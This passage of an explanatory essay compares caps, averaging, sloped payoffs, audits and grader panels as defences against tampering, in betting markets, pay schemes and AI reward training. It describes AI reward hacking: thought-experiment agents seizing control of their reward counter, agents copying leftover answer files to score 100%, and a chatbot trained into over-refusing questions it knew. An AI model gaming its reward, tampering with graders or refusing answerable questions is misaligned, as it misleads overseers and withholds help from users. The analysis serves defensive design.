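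Rescaling did well in this test, but it doesn't cap the payoff, because it divides every score by the same range. An exploit that scores 50 still scores about 55 times as much as honest work that scores 0.9, so it needs to succeed only 1.8% of the time to match honest work on average. When Fu and colleagues trained for a second pass, the win rate fell for rescaling and for the averaged reward model but stayed high for PAR.

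They then compared PAR with the unaltered reward on four base models. Two collapsed without PAR, and their win rates fell to zero or close to it. A third got gradually worse, and the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Base, improved steadily with or without PAR.

The benefits were smaller under GRPO, the training method that scores each response relative to others in its group. Fu and colleagues point out that GRPO has no critic to destabilise. GRPO also limits extreme rewards by dividing by the group's standard deviation. In the groups of five they used, no response can get a weight above 2, however high its score. With Llama 3.1-8B, the win rate under GRPO fell from about 68% to 52% with the unaltered reward. With PAR it still declined, but more slowly, and ended near 62%. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the unaltered reward did slightly better than PAR.

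PAR's main advantage is that it gives developers more time to stop training before the chatbot gets worse. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it does little to improve the best version reached during training. They tested it only on conversation. On several of the models, a simpler method that learns directly from human comparisons, without a reward model, did as well or better. Language models did most of the judging. Two members of the team checked 200 comparisons by hand and put PAR's win rate at 70% and 71.5%, close to the language model's 68.5%. This is reassuring, though they were judging their own method.

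### Capping the average instead of each reward

Kwa and colleagues note that capping each reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, in which a model earns enormous rewards at almost no KL penalty without becoming more useful. But they warn that if developers cap the average reward instead, nearly all of the best policies will be no more useful than the base policy.

Suppose a developer gives full marks to any chatbot that raises its average reward by 1 point, with nothing extra for larger gains. If quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the chatbot can get full marks by writing better responses, at a KL divergence of 0.5. If rewards have the 1/*t*² tail used earlier, it can also get full marks by producing rewards above one million once in two million responses instead of once in a trillion, at a KL divergence of about 0.000006. Both policies get the same marks, but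 the second, which is useless, incurs about 1/80,000 of the KL penalty.

If the developer instead caps each response's score at 10, the million-point responses add at most 0.000005 to the average, so the chatbot has to improve its ordinary responses. PAR caps scores in this way. Targets for people can have the same flaw. A salesperson who has to average $10,000 across 100 customers can meet the target with one invented sale of $1 million.

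### Making a capped reward more certain

Even with a cap on every reward, an agent can gain by making the reward more certain. Suppose a machine gets 1 point if it has made at least nine paperclips. It has made ten and is 99% sure that it counted correctly. More paperclips are worth almost nothing to it, but checking the count could still raise its expected reward by up to 0.01.

Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) mentions this problem as the reason a machine with a bounded reward might "obsessively count" its paperclips. The post is mainly about a different design, the satisficer, which stops when its expected reward reaches a target. A satisficer with a target of nine stops once it is 90% sure it has made ten paperclips, so it doesn't need to count them again.

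Armstrong argues that satisficers still aren't safe. A maximiser, an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected reward, is at least as good as a satisficer at reaching any target. If a satisficer can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may therefore be the easiest way to reach its target.

In one reader's example, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If it loses the toss, it gets eight paperclips. If it wins, it can take nine or refuse them and get ten. A satisficer would take the nine, so before the toss it expects 8.5, which is below its target. A maximiser would refuse the nine and get ten, so it expects 9. The satisficer can therefore meet its target by turning itself into a maximiser before the toss.

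The example works only because the target applies to the average. If the agent's reward can never exceed 9, ten paperclips are worth no more than nine, both strategies average 8.5, and the agent has no reason to change. Another reader made the same distinction with a gamble that has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The gamble averages ten paperclips, so it satisfies an agent with an average target of nine, but it is almost worthless to an agent with a cap of nine on each outcome. Kwa and colleagues found the same difference between bounding the average and bounding each reward.

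Armstrong agreed with one critic that an agent with a capped reward is already a maximiser, and that the rest of their disagreement was about words. Under a pass-or-fail cap, the agent maximises the probability of reaching the limit. Other readers thought such an agent might be less ambitious. An agent with a goal of only nine paperclips might ask people for them, since trying to seize every factory would provoke opposition and could fail. But controlling whoever counts the paperclips might be the safest way to guarantee nine.

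Requiring the agent to stay above its target can make tampering worse. According to one comment, such an agent could blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the target, because its estimate can't fall if it receives no more information.

These are thought experiments about agents that plan ahead, and training may not produce such agents. Also, an agent that is 99% sure of getting the maximum reward of 1 can raise its expected reward by at most 0.01 by tampering, so even a small penalty or a modest chance of losing the reward should deter it. The argument is most worrying when the agent expects tampering to carry no penalty and go undetected, or when honest work leaves a large chance of failure.

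### A $200 limit on baseball bets

Betting companies in the United States let customers bet on single baseball pitches, such as whether the next one will be a ball (a pitch outside the area where the batter is expected to hit it). The pitcher alone can decide the outcome of such a bet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2025) accused two Cleveland Guardians pitchers, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, of rigging pitches for gamblers, who won at least $450,000.

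In December 2026 a jury convicted Clase on all four counts, including conspiracy to influence sports contests by bribery (Defector, *Emmanuel Clase And Luis Ortiz's Guilty Verdict Doesn't Solve Anything*, 2026). It convicted Ortiz of conspiracy to launder money and acquitted him of the other charges (PBS News, *Two Cleveland Guardians pitchers convicted in gambling conspiracy*, 2026).

Most of these bets were not long shots. In the transaction the indictment describes most fully, two gamblers bet about $13,000 that Ortiz's first pitch of an inning would be a ball, and collected about $26,000, which means they bet at even odds. According to the indictment, the bribes for that pitch came to $10,000, which would have left the gamblers a profit of about $3,000. The bets were attractive because a pitcher could control the result and one bad pitch rarely affects a game.

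Five days after prosecutors filed the indictment, MLB (2025), the North American baseball league, announced a limit of $200 on each bet on a single pitch. It also barred these bets from parlays, which combine several bets and pay only if all of them win. The companies that agreed to the rules account for more than 98% of the US betting market. MLB explained that one player can settle a bet on a pitch, whereas most bets on players depend on several events and people.

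The limit applies to the stake, so it protects even-money bets much better than long shots. The next table shows how many winning $200 bets at fair odds would recover $10,000 in bribes.

| Honest probability | Profit on a winning $200 bet | Winning bets needed to recover $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $200 | 50 |
| 0.1 | $1,800 | 6 |
| 0.05 | $3,800 | 3 |
| 0.01 | $19,800 | 1 |

If profit were limited to $200 per bet, a tamperer would need 50 winning bets to make $10,000, whatever the odds. This limit would be the better rule for a market with many long shots, because a tamperer with a fixed stake gains most from those.

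The ban on parlays partly makes up for this, because parlays turn likely outcomes into long shots. The gamblers often bet that one of Clase's pitches would be both a ball and slower than a certain speed, and a pitcher can arrange both with the same throw. If each outcome had a 40% chance and the two were independent, a $200 bet on one of them would pay $500 at fair odds, while a $200 parlay on both would pay $1,250.

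Without the ban, gamblers could also have used parlays to get around the limit. A gambler might combine a rigged pitch with a bet on a team that was 95% certain to win, and stake $10,000 on the pair. At fair odds, with the pitch priced as an even bet, her average profit would be $10,000, the same as if she had staked it all on the pitch.

Rigging a pitch isn't perfectly reliable either. One gambler's parlays included predictions that eight of Clase's pitches would be balls, and about seven were right. The other time, the batter swung at a pitch that would have been a ball. With one failure in eight, recovering $10,000 at even odds would take about 67 bets of $200 instead of 50.

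Front Office Sports asks whether a $200 betting limit is low enough, given that the pitchers allegedly took bribes as small as $5,000. At even odds, 25 winning $200 bets would cover a bribe of that size. The limit should stop two people from making thousands on a pitch by themselves, but a larger group could still do it.

Ohio's gambling regulator had been preparing a stricter measure, a ban on live bets on individual players' actions, but dropped it after the agreement, according to Legal Sports Report's *Ohio Regulator Drops Plans To Ban Player-Specific Live Bets*. The regulator can now audit betting companies to check that they apply the new limit, according to WFMJ's *Gov. DeWine praises MLB for new limits on micro-prop betting*.

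In March 2026, MLB named Polymarket its official prediction market, and the two agreed to restrict contracts on individual pitches, managers' decisions and umpires' performance (MLB, 2026). MLB also agreed to share information with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US regulator of these markets, and said it would require other exchanges to add protections to their rules.

It will be hard to tell how well the limit works. The charges and the limit came within a week of each other, so if suspicious bets become rarer, fear of prison could be the reason rather than the limit. Rigged pitches are also hard to recognise. Prosecutors questioned 18 of Clase's pitches, and the catcher who caught seven of them testified that he noticed nothing unusual, according to Defector.

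### Splitting a bet between accounts

How well a limit on each bet or each customer works depends on how well the betting company can identify its customers. MLB announced a limit on wagers but did not mention one on a customer's total stake on a pitch. Even if companies enforce a limit for each customer, gamblers can recruit friends. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that one of the gamblers already had accounts with two betting companies and got somebody else to open a third for him. Several associates bet on the same pitches.

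Splitting a bet among accomplices is riskier for even bets than for long shots. If a gambler needs 50 people to place $200 each on an even bet, and each has a 2% chance of telling investigators, the chance that at least one talks is 64%. For a long shot with a 5% chance of happening without tampering, she needs only three people, and the chance that one talks falls to 6%. An accomplice did talk at Clase's trial, where a member of the gambling ring who was cooperating with prosecutors testified that he had made tens of thousands of dollars from bets on Clase's pitches, according to Law360's *Gambler Tells Jury Crew Bet On Guardians Inside Pitch Info*.

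On a blockchain market, one person may be able to trade from many wallets without help. Unless the exchange checks identities, a limit on each wallet is then little more than an inconvenience. Many small bets can also look less suspicious than one large bet, so a limit might make tampering less profitable but harder to notice.

Caps on AI rewards have a similar weakness. If the cap is 1 point per task, an exploit that works on 1,000 training tasks can still earn 1,000 points. The cap stops one unusually high score from dominating training, but a model can still learn an exploit that earns a modest reward on almost every task.

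### Insurable interest

Insurance is a huge market in unlikely events, and many of those events are easy to cause. Suppose a house worth $300,000 has a one in 1,000 chance of burning down this year. Fair insurance costs $300 and pays 1,000 times as much after a fire. Anyone could raise the probability of that payout to nearly one by setting the house on fire.

In fire insurance, the main protection is the insurable-interest rule, which lets people insure only things whose loss would hurt them. An owner who burns down her $300,000 house and collects $300,000 gains nothing, but a stranger with the same policy would gain the full $300,000. Insurers also limit the payment to the size of the loss, because an owner with $500,000 of cover on that house would make $200,000 from a fire. The cap therefore varies with what each person stands to lose.

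Capping an insurance payout at the value of the house can fail when circumstances change. If the house falls in value to $200,000 and the insurer still pays $300,000, the owner has a reason to burn it down. But the cap deals with the incentive before anyone sets a fire, and it works even when a fire would be very unlikely without tampering.

Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, propose applying the same reasoning to prediction markets. They draw on life insurance law, which refuses to recognise a policy that somebody takes out on a stranger's life, instead of waiting to prosecute a murder. They call a contract "corruption-prone" if one or more traders can materially influence the event, directly or through people they influence. They want exchanges and the CFTC to keep such contracts off the market, especially those on small, specific outcomes.

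Macey and Enriques would apply the restriction to the contract itself, so nobody could trade it. They don't propose requiring every trader to have an insurable interest. That would exclude most people from prediction markets, including many with useful information, because few traders lose money if, say, a hurricane reaches Florida. Macey and Enriques would let people trade on information they obtained lawfully, since informed trading generally makes the price more accurate.

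Unlike a cap, refusing to list a contract can't be evaded by splitting bets between accounts. It also doesn't depend on proving afterwards that a pitcher missed on purpose. The drawback is losing the forecast. That hardly matters for a single pitch, since nobody needs to know in advance whether it will be a ball. But a forecast of a software release date could be valuable to the company and its customers, and the engineers who can influence the date also know the most about it. A low limit on each trader's possible winnings might be better there.

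The proposal's effect also depends on how broadly regulators read its definition. Somebody can influence almost every political or business event, so a broad reading would exclude much of what prediction markets now offer. Macey and Enriques describe their proposal as narrow, but even a narrow test would need rules for whole categories of contract, because CFTC-regulated exchanges listed about 220 contracts in all of 2021 and more than 8,000 in May 2026 alone.

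Banning a bet may also move it to unmonitored markets. MLB cited the regulated betting market's transparency and data as a reason to preserve it, and a betting-integrity firm was the first to flag two of Ortiz's pitches, according to Defector. If gamblers had placed the same bets with an illegal bookmaker, investigators might never have seen them.

### The costs of a cap

A cap can encourage people to tamper in a different way, by moving results from one period to another. Suppose a manager's bonus is 1% of annual profit above $10 million, with a maximum of $50,000, which she reaches at a profit of $15 million. This year's actual profit is $18 million, and she expects $12 million next year. She could misstate both years' accounts by delaying $3 million of this year's profit until next year. She would still get the maximum bonus this year, and next year's bonus would rise from $20,000 to $50,000,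 even though the company had earned nothing extra.

The lower limit can have the same effect. If this year's profit is only $8 million, she gets no bonus anyway. By moving $2 million of it into next year, she raises next year's bonus by $20,000. Between the two limits, she has an incentive to bring profits forward and collect the bonus sooner.

In 1985 the accounting researcher Paul Healy found that managers of large US companies tended to make accounting choices that lowered reported profits when their bonus had reached its upper limit, or when profits were too low to earn one. In 1995 Robert Holthausen, David Larcker and Richard Sloan used more detailed data on bonuses and found the same behaviour at the upper limit, but not when profits were too low to earn a bonus. The evidence is therefore stronger for caps than for minimum targets.

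The economist Michael Jensen argued in 2003 that bonuses with targets and caps in effect pay managers to lie. He recommended that pay rise in a straight line with results, with no jump at the target and no cap. Under that scheme, moving $3 million between years in the example would not change the manager's total bonus. But removing the cap also removes the limit on what a manager can gain by inventing results. At 1% of profit, a manager who can fake $100 million in profit would collect $1 million instead of at most $50,000. Whether a cap is worth having depends on whether it is easier to shift real profits or invent false ones.

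An employer can also weaken a cap by raising the pay it is tied to. Since 2014 the European Union has limited bankers' bonuses to the level of their fixed pay, or twice that with shareholders' approval. Without that approval, a bank that raises a banker's salary from €500,000 to €800,000 also raises the limit on her bonus by €300,000. Stefano Colonnello, Michael Koetter and Konstantin Wagner found that banks responded to the cap by raising fixed pay. They found no fall in risk-taking, though they considered that evidence only suggestive. Their study measured risk, not misconduct, so it provides little evidence about tampering.

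Finally, a capped reward is the same for an excellent result as for a good one. In the earlier invented example of a search for faster computer code, about 1,000 valid programs and nine flawed ones, out of 10,000, seem to run more than twice as fast as the original. Only about six seem to run more than ten times as fast, and five of those are flawed.

If the developer caps the score at a doubling of speed and picks at random among the programs that reach it, the chance of choosing a flawed one falls from almost 100% to 0.9%. But her chance of choosing the one unflawed program that is ten times as fast is about one in 1,000. She can recover some of this loss by using the uncapped scores to pick the six fastest programs and sending them to an expert who can recognise the flaw. This lets her find the best unflawed program without rewarding the search for an extreme score.

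## Does averaging or reshaping the payoff work better than a cap?

A cap limits what a tamperer can win, but it doesn't make tampering any harder. In August 2026 Polymarket tried to do that by changing how its five-minute Bitcoin contracts settle. The contracts had compared one price reading at the start of each window with another at the end. They now compare two averages, each covering the 60 seconds up to that moment. (For the first week the averages covered only 30 seconds.)

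A push in the last ten seconds moves a 60-second average by only a sixth as much as it moves the price. Suppose the starting average was $100,000 and Bitcoin spent the first 50 seconds of the final minute at $99,980. Someone betting on a rise had to lift the price by $20 under the old rule, but under the new one has to lift it by $120, or begin earlier and hold it up for longer.

Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August. In the earlier period, 921 wallets met their definition of a manipulator and together made $7.4 million in windows that ended with an unusually large burst of Bitcoin orders. In the later period, the same wallets made $8,000 in such windows, and only 323 of them were still trading. The pushes also stopped working. Before the change, a side priced at 90 cents or more lost 27% of the time when there was a push against it and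 0.7% of the time otherwise. Afterwards, the figures were 2.5% and 2.0%.

Both results are weaker evidence than they look. The rule for choosing wallets again selects ones that won, so some of their profit would have disappeared anyway. A late price move also counts for only a sixth under the new payoff rule, so favourites would have lost less often even if every late order had been a response to news.

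The change in when people traded is more convincing. Before August, the final jump in order flow was about 3.3 times as large in nearly even windows as in the others. Afterwards there was no detectable difference. News has no reason to stop arriving in close windows because Polymarket has changed its settlement rule. (The comparison isn't exact, because Dai and colleagues judged closeness ten seconds before the end under the old rule and 60 seconds before it under the new one.)

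Other things changed that summer too. Bloomberg reported the first version of the study on 15 July, three weeks before the switch, and the publicity may have scared off some manipulators. Betting per window also fell from about $35,600 to $22,600, which left less to win. That fall of about a third can't explain the loss of nearly all the profit, but publicity might explain some of it. Comparing the three weeks after the Bloomberg story with the weeks before it would help separate the effect of the publicity from that of the switch.

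### Did the manipulators adapt?

A manipulator could respond to the new rule by spreading her orders over the whole final minute. Dai and colleagues found that order flow did rise by 3% to 9% in some earlier parts of that minute, but the increase wasn't concentrated in close windows. In the tenth of windows with the largest net order flow over the full minute, underdogs won more often, which either manipulation or news would cause. Traders' total winnings in those windows were about the same as in others, at $5,700 compared with $5,600.

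They also searched for new manipulators, which matters because anyone can open a new wallet. The 184 wallets that met the profit test under this wider definition made $1.1 million in windows with heavy order flow, but $3.5 million in the others. Their owners look more like generally successful traders than people who profit from pushes.

Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract also settled on single readings, and it was the most heavily traded contract of this kind before the five-minute version arrived. Dai and colleagues compared the moments when it settled with the five-minute marks in between, then subtracted the same difference from before the contract existed. They found that late order flow rose 7%, compared with 50% for the five-minute contract, and that the price didn't reverse afterwards.

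A longer contract gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so a push decides the outcome less often. If the price moves at random, a typical move over fifteen minutes is about 1.7 times as large as one over five, so a small push decides the outcome about 42% less often. That seems too small to explain the whole difference. Perhaps the remaining gain no longer covered the cost of a push, or perhaps traders hadn't yet discovered the method. The switch to an average is better evidence, because it changed the rule on a contract that people were already manipulating.

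Traders can evade a position limit, but not an average, by opening more accounts. However, an average protects only against brief tampering. If the Paris temperature bets had settled on the day's highest hourly average instead of its highest reading, a five-minute spike of 4°C would have added only a third of a degree, but a heater left beside the sensor for an hour could still have added the full 4°C. Using the median of readings from three weather stations would have made a spike at one of them almost useless.

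### What averaging costs honest users

An average partly reflects old prices. Suppose someone who owns Bitcoin wants to protect herself against a loss over the next five minutes, so she buys a contract that pays if the average price in the final minute is low enough. Bitcoin drops just before the close, but most of that minute's prices were higher and keep the average up, so her contract pays nothing.

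If the price moves at random with steady volatility, comparing two 60-second averages instead of the exact starting and final prices changes the winner in about 12% of five-minute contracts, about 7% of fifteen-minute contracts and under 1% of daily contracts. Averaging therefore harms honest users least on long contracts, which are already harder to manipulate.

How a benchmark weights its data also matters. In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) study official prices that administrators calculate from market trades. They treat such a price as an estimate of fair value, based on trades by people who may profit from distorting the estimate. Their analysis supports the commonly used volume-weighted average, which counts each trade in proportion to its size.

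Suppose nine honest traders each buy 1,000 barrels of oil at $100, and a manipulator buys 1,000 at $110. The average price is $101 whether you weight the trades equally or by volume. If the manipulator splits her purchase into nine small trades, the equally weighted average rises to $105, but the volume-weighted average stays at $101. In the working-paper version, Duffie and Dworczak show that the volume-weighted average is the best unbiased weighted average if the administrator can't detect or deter this kind of splitting.

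### A slope instead of a jump

An exchange could also make the payoff rise gradually instead of jumping from nothing to $1 at Bitcoin's starting price. Suppose the payoff rises steadily from nothing if Bitcoin ends $100 below its starting price to $1 if it ends $100 above. A $20 push covers a tenth of that $200 range, so it adds at most 10 cents to each contract's payoff instead of as much as $1.

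The average gain may not fall, however, because a push now gains something in many more windows. Suppose half of all windows end in the $200 range, spread evenly across it. Under the old payoff, a push earns someone with 1,000 contracts $1,000 in the 5% of windows that would have ended less than $20 short. Under the sloping payoff, it earns them $100 in about half of all windows. The average gain is $50 per window in both cases.

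A sloped payoff helps because each push on the price costs the trader money. The next table assumes that she can see the price near the close and pushes it only when she will profit.

| Cost of each push | Average profit per window with a jump | Average profit per window with a slope |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $50 | $47.50 | $25 |
| $150 | $42.50 | $0 |

The slope stops her pushes if they are expensive, but if they are cheap, she pushes about ten times as often as before, which is worse for everyone who relies on the Bitcoin price. If she has to tamper before she knows whether the result will be close, the slope doesn't reduce her average profit, however much a push costs.

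Dai and colleagues find a similar problem in the model they use when they add random noise to the settlement price, so that a trader's expected payoff rises gradually near the threshold instead of jumping. A moderate increase in the noise raises the manipulator's profit, because the outcome stays uncertain over a wider range of prices. Only a very large amount of noise removes the profit, by turning the contract into a coin toss.

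### Why straight-line pay stops gambling

Pay plans have jumps too. Suppose an employee receives $1,000 if her output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise, and she can see that it will be 50. If she takes a fair gamble that makes her output either 0 or 100 with equal probability, her average output is still 50, but her expected pay rises from nothing to $500. With an output of 90, she could take a fair gamble with a 90% chance of reaching 100, which would raise her expected pay to $900. With an output of 10, the chance would be 10% and her expected pay $100.

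By gambling, she has turned the bonus into average pay of $10 per unit of output. Her employer could pay $10 per unit directly, at the same average cost and without the gambles. *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) generalizes this to an employee who works, privately sees how much she has produced, and can then freely take any fair gamble with it. To stop her from gambling, the employer has to make her utility concave in output, meaning that each extra unit adds no more to her utility than the one before.

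For an employee who cares only about average pay and can't be fined, the best concave contract is one where pay rises in a straight line with results. As in Innes's model, the employer would like to concentrate pay on high results, but can't because that would encourage gambling. Capping the straight-line contract would also deter gambling, since it would still be concave. Barron and colleagues show that for any contract with strictly diminishing rewards, some straight-line contract motivates the employee better and exposes the employer to less risk.

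An employer can offer steeper rewards to a cautious employee without tempting her to gamble. If her utility is the square root of her pay, the employer can pay $2,500 for an output of 50 and $10,000 for an output of 100. An even gamble between outputs of 0 and 100 then gives her an average utility of 50, the same as the safe $2,500, even though it doubles her average pay.

In the 2018 version, Barron and colleagues also consider gambles that cost the employee something. The best contract can then reward high output a little more than proportionally, as long as the extra reward is too small to make the gamble worthwhile. They find that an employee who can move output between periods creates the same problem as one who can gamble. Pay that rises in a straight line with output solves both problems, which supports Jensen's case against targets and caps in managers' bonuses.

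The result depends on which gambles are available. In *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers* (Palomino and Prat, 2002), a fund manager chooses her effort and the riskiness of her portfolio, and the best contract is a fixed bonus for beating a threshold. Her choice of risks is more restricted than that of the employee in Barron and colleagues' model, who at 90 can always find a gamble that pays exactly 100 nine times in ten. A threshold is therefore most dangerous when people can tailor their risks to it, as they can with options and other derivatives.

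### A guarantee against unknown actions

*Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) also arrives at straight-line pay, but from a different starting point. In the model, an employer knows only some of the things an employee could do, and judges each contract by the worst that could happen under it.

Suppose the employee gets a third of output and has a known option that would earn her $400 on average after the cost of her effort. She may have other options, but she won't choose one that earns her less. Since the employer keeps $2 for every $1 she receives, the employer is sure of at least $800 on average. Carroll proves that no contract guarantees the employer more than the best linear one.

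A cap can weaken this guarantee. Suppose the known option takes no effort and produces $600 or $1,800 with equal probability. Her third is $400 on average, so the employer is guaranteed an average of $800. If the employer caps her pay at $400, the same option earns her only $300 on average. She would then prefer a safer but less productive activity that produces just over $900 every time, which leaves the employer with about $600.

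However, Carroll's guarantee assumes that measured output is real. If the employee invents $1,200 of sales, she still collects $400, and the employer loses $400 instead of gaining $800. A linear contract removes the reward for gambling but pays the same rate for falsified output as for real output, with no upper limit.

A cap on linear pay would limit that loss without rewarding gambling, but it would bring back the incentive to move results between periods.

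### Criteria nobody can see in advance

Employers can also make a payoff harder to exploit by keeping part of it secret. The economists Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer modelled an employee who has two tasks and knows better than her employer which is easier. She may neglect one task if she knows how much each counts. Hiding those weights gives her a reason to work on both, but it also exposes her to more risk.

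This depends on her being cautious. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides which task counts, and each of her ten hours earns $100 if she spends it on that task. Spending all ten on one task earns $1,000 or nothing, while splitting them evenly earns $500 for certain. The average is $500 either way, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to split her time, and if one task is slightly easier, she will do only that one. To get her to do both, the employer would need a rule that pays only if both tasks reach a certain standard.

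Randomness can even help someone who manipulates long shots. Suppose Polymarket had settled its contracts on the price at one randomly chosen second of the final minute instead of on an average. A ten-second push would have a one-in-six chance of covering that second. If Bitcoin were $15 below its starting price and a contract on a rise cost 5 cents, pushing the price up by $20 for ten seconds would make the contract worth about 17 cents on average. With a 60-second average, the same push would add only $3.33 to the settlement price, and the contract would still lose. Averaging protects much better here because it weakens every push.

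Secrecy also fails if the person or program can find the answer. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes AI agents that could read files left over from earlier evaluations, including the expected answers. On one set of contract-analysis tasks, they scored 100% by copying what they found. The score fell to 68.1% after the researchers removed the files and the agents' tools.

### Delayed pay and targeted audits

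A company can hold back a bonus for several years and cancel it if the results turn out to be false. Suppose 30% of undiscovered frauds come to light each year. After three years the company will have caught about two thirds of them, so a falsified $50,000 bonus is worth about $17,000 on average. An honest employee gets the full amount, but if she would accept 8% less to be paid a year earlier, the three-year delay makes the bonus worth about a fifth less to her.

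The delay reduces the gain from a fraud by the same proportion whether the bonus was likely or unlikely, so long shots remain the best target. It also works only if the truth comes out before the delay ends. Foster and Young's fund managers could still collect their bonuses after a five-year delay, because the disaster they were betting against might not happen for decades.

Audits can deal with long shots more directly if organisers aim them at extreme results. Consider a salesperson on a 1% commission who loses the commission and pays a $10,000 fine if an audit catches an invented sale. To make the fraud unprofitable on average, the probability of an audit has to be at least

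commission / (commission + fine).

That comes to 9% for an invented sale of $100,000, 50% for $1 million and 91% for $10 million. The probability should rise smoothly, because if the company audits every sale above $1 million and none below, cheats will report sales of $999,000.

Auditing nearly all of the largest payoffs need not be expensive, since honest people rarely earn them. If an exchange investigates every contract that pays out after trading at a tenth of a cent, it will investigate only about one in 1,000 of the contracts that trade at that price. It could hold the money until the investigation ends. However, a good enough fake will still pass the audit.

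*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) analyses audits of forecasters whose predictions affect the event. Proper scoring rules are a common way to pay forecasters. Under these rules, an honest forecast earns the most on average if it has no effect on the outcome. Chan proves that when forecasts do affect outcomes, the rules reward dishonest forecasts, except in special cases such as an honest probability of exactly 50%.

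In one version of the model, the true probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. The forecaster loses the square of her error, so she benefits from making the outcome more predictable. If the honest probability is 80% and it moves a fifth of the way towards her forecast, her best forecast is 90%. If the honest probability is 5%, her best forecast is zero, which makes an unlikely event even less likely. Someone holding a long-shot contract would do the opposite. In another version, where extreme forecasts make the event less predictable, the bias is reversed.

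Audits reduce the bias. The forecaster's best forecast in the 80% case falls from 90% to about 81% if the average audit penalty is five times the square of the difference between her forecast and the honest probability. To remove the bias entirely, Chan pays forecasters a fixed amount and relies on audit penalties that increase with the size of the misreport. The forecaster then can't earn more by changing the event.

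Flat pay gives the forecaster no reason to research the question, though, and the auditor needs some idea of the honest probability to recognise a misreport. Chan also acknowledges that it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. During training, a developer can give a low score to an answer that fails an audit. If the developer discovers the cheating later, she can't take back the reward, but she can return to an earlier copy of the model.

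### Partial credit for AI models

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model to maximise its average score, so it already resembles linear pay. A model that scores 0 or 100 with equal probability has the same average as one that always scores 50. But a faked score counts in full, just as an invented sale does under linear pay.

Developers can make the payoff rise gradually by giving partial credit. If a coding task has ten tests, a program that passes seven can score 0.7 instead of 0. An exploit that passes all ten then gains only 0.3 over the honest attempt instead of 1.

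GRPO can cancel the benefit of partial credit because it divides by the spread of scores within each group. If 15 honest attempts score 0.7 and one exploit scores 1, the exploit gets a weight of 3.87, the same as if the honest attempts had scored 0. Without the division, partial credit reduces the exploit's weight from 0.94 to 0.28.

Partial credit helps more under GRPO when honest attempts earn different scores. If eight honest attempts score 0.5 and seven score 0.9, the exploit's weight falls to about 1.4 and each of the seven better attempts gets a weight of about 0.9, so training reinforces good work as well as cheating. The developer still has to protect each test, because a model can earn partial credit by faking a single one.

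### Averaging several graders

A developer who uses AI models as graders can make the scores harder to exploit by averaging the scores from several graders. If a response gets 10 undeserved points from one grader and none from nine others, the average rises by only 1 point. With *k* independent graders, one grader's error counts for 1/*k* as much.

Graders often make the same mistakes, however. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for the variance of the average error:

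σ² × (1/*k* + ρ(*k* − 1)/*k*),

where σ² is the variance of one grader's error and ρ is the average correlation between two graders' errors. If ρ is zero, ten graders reduce the variance to a tenth. If ρ is 0.3, they reduce it only to 37%, and an unlimited number of graders would still leave 30%.

Three recent studies measured this correlation for panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models provided about as much evidence as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on about 5% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product information for online shops, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used ten models. The last column of the table gives the formula's result for an unlimited number of graders with the same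 average correlation.

| Panel | Graders | Equivalent number of independent graders | Most that similar graders could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 3.5 | 4.9 |

Using models from different families helps a little. In *SynthAVE*, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.34 between models in different families. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, prompt style or random seed did not eliminate shared errors.

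Averaging also protects poorly against heavy-tailed errors, even independent ones. Suppose each grader overrates a response by more than *t* with probability 1/*t*². One grader makes an error above 100 once in 10,000 responses. The average of five does so about once in 50,000, because a single error above 500 is enough. The median of five does so about once in 100 billion, because at least three graders must make errors above 100 on the same response. A median therefore protects far better than an average against rare, extreme errors, provided the graders don't share them.

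Training favours whatever raises the panel's score, so errors the evaluators share become more important. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to solve school mathematics problems using the average score from four evaluators. One was the model itself, and the other three came from different developers. The average score rose more smoothly than a single evaluator's had, and accuracy improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the panel's score kept rising.

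Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, found a similar weakness. They trained two chatbots to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned half a point, and a rejected answer earned nothing. In one case, the grader was so strict that it accepted only 35% of the answers the chatbot gave before training. It rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. The chatbot then answered "I don't know" for 98% of the other former-state capitals it had known, although it could still name most of them when the researchers blocked that phrase.

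A majority vote of five equally strict graders was hardly better. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the chatbots refused 85% and 95% of the questions about capitals in the two cases tested. The graders came from different developers but mostly rejected the same answers. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the problem.

Removing the outside graders worked better. Yue and Vance rewarded each chatbot for giving the answer that most of its own samples gave before training, and for saying "I don't know" where those samples disagreed. The chatbots then refused to answer only about one in ten questions about capitals they knew, and on new questions they did about as well overall as chatbots trained with the correct answers. This works for short factual questions that a chatbot can often answer already, but it would be less useful for a hard coding task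 on which nearly every attempt fails.

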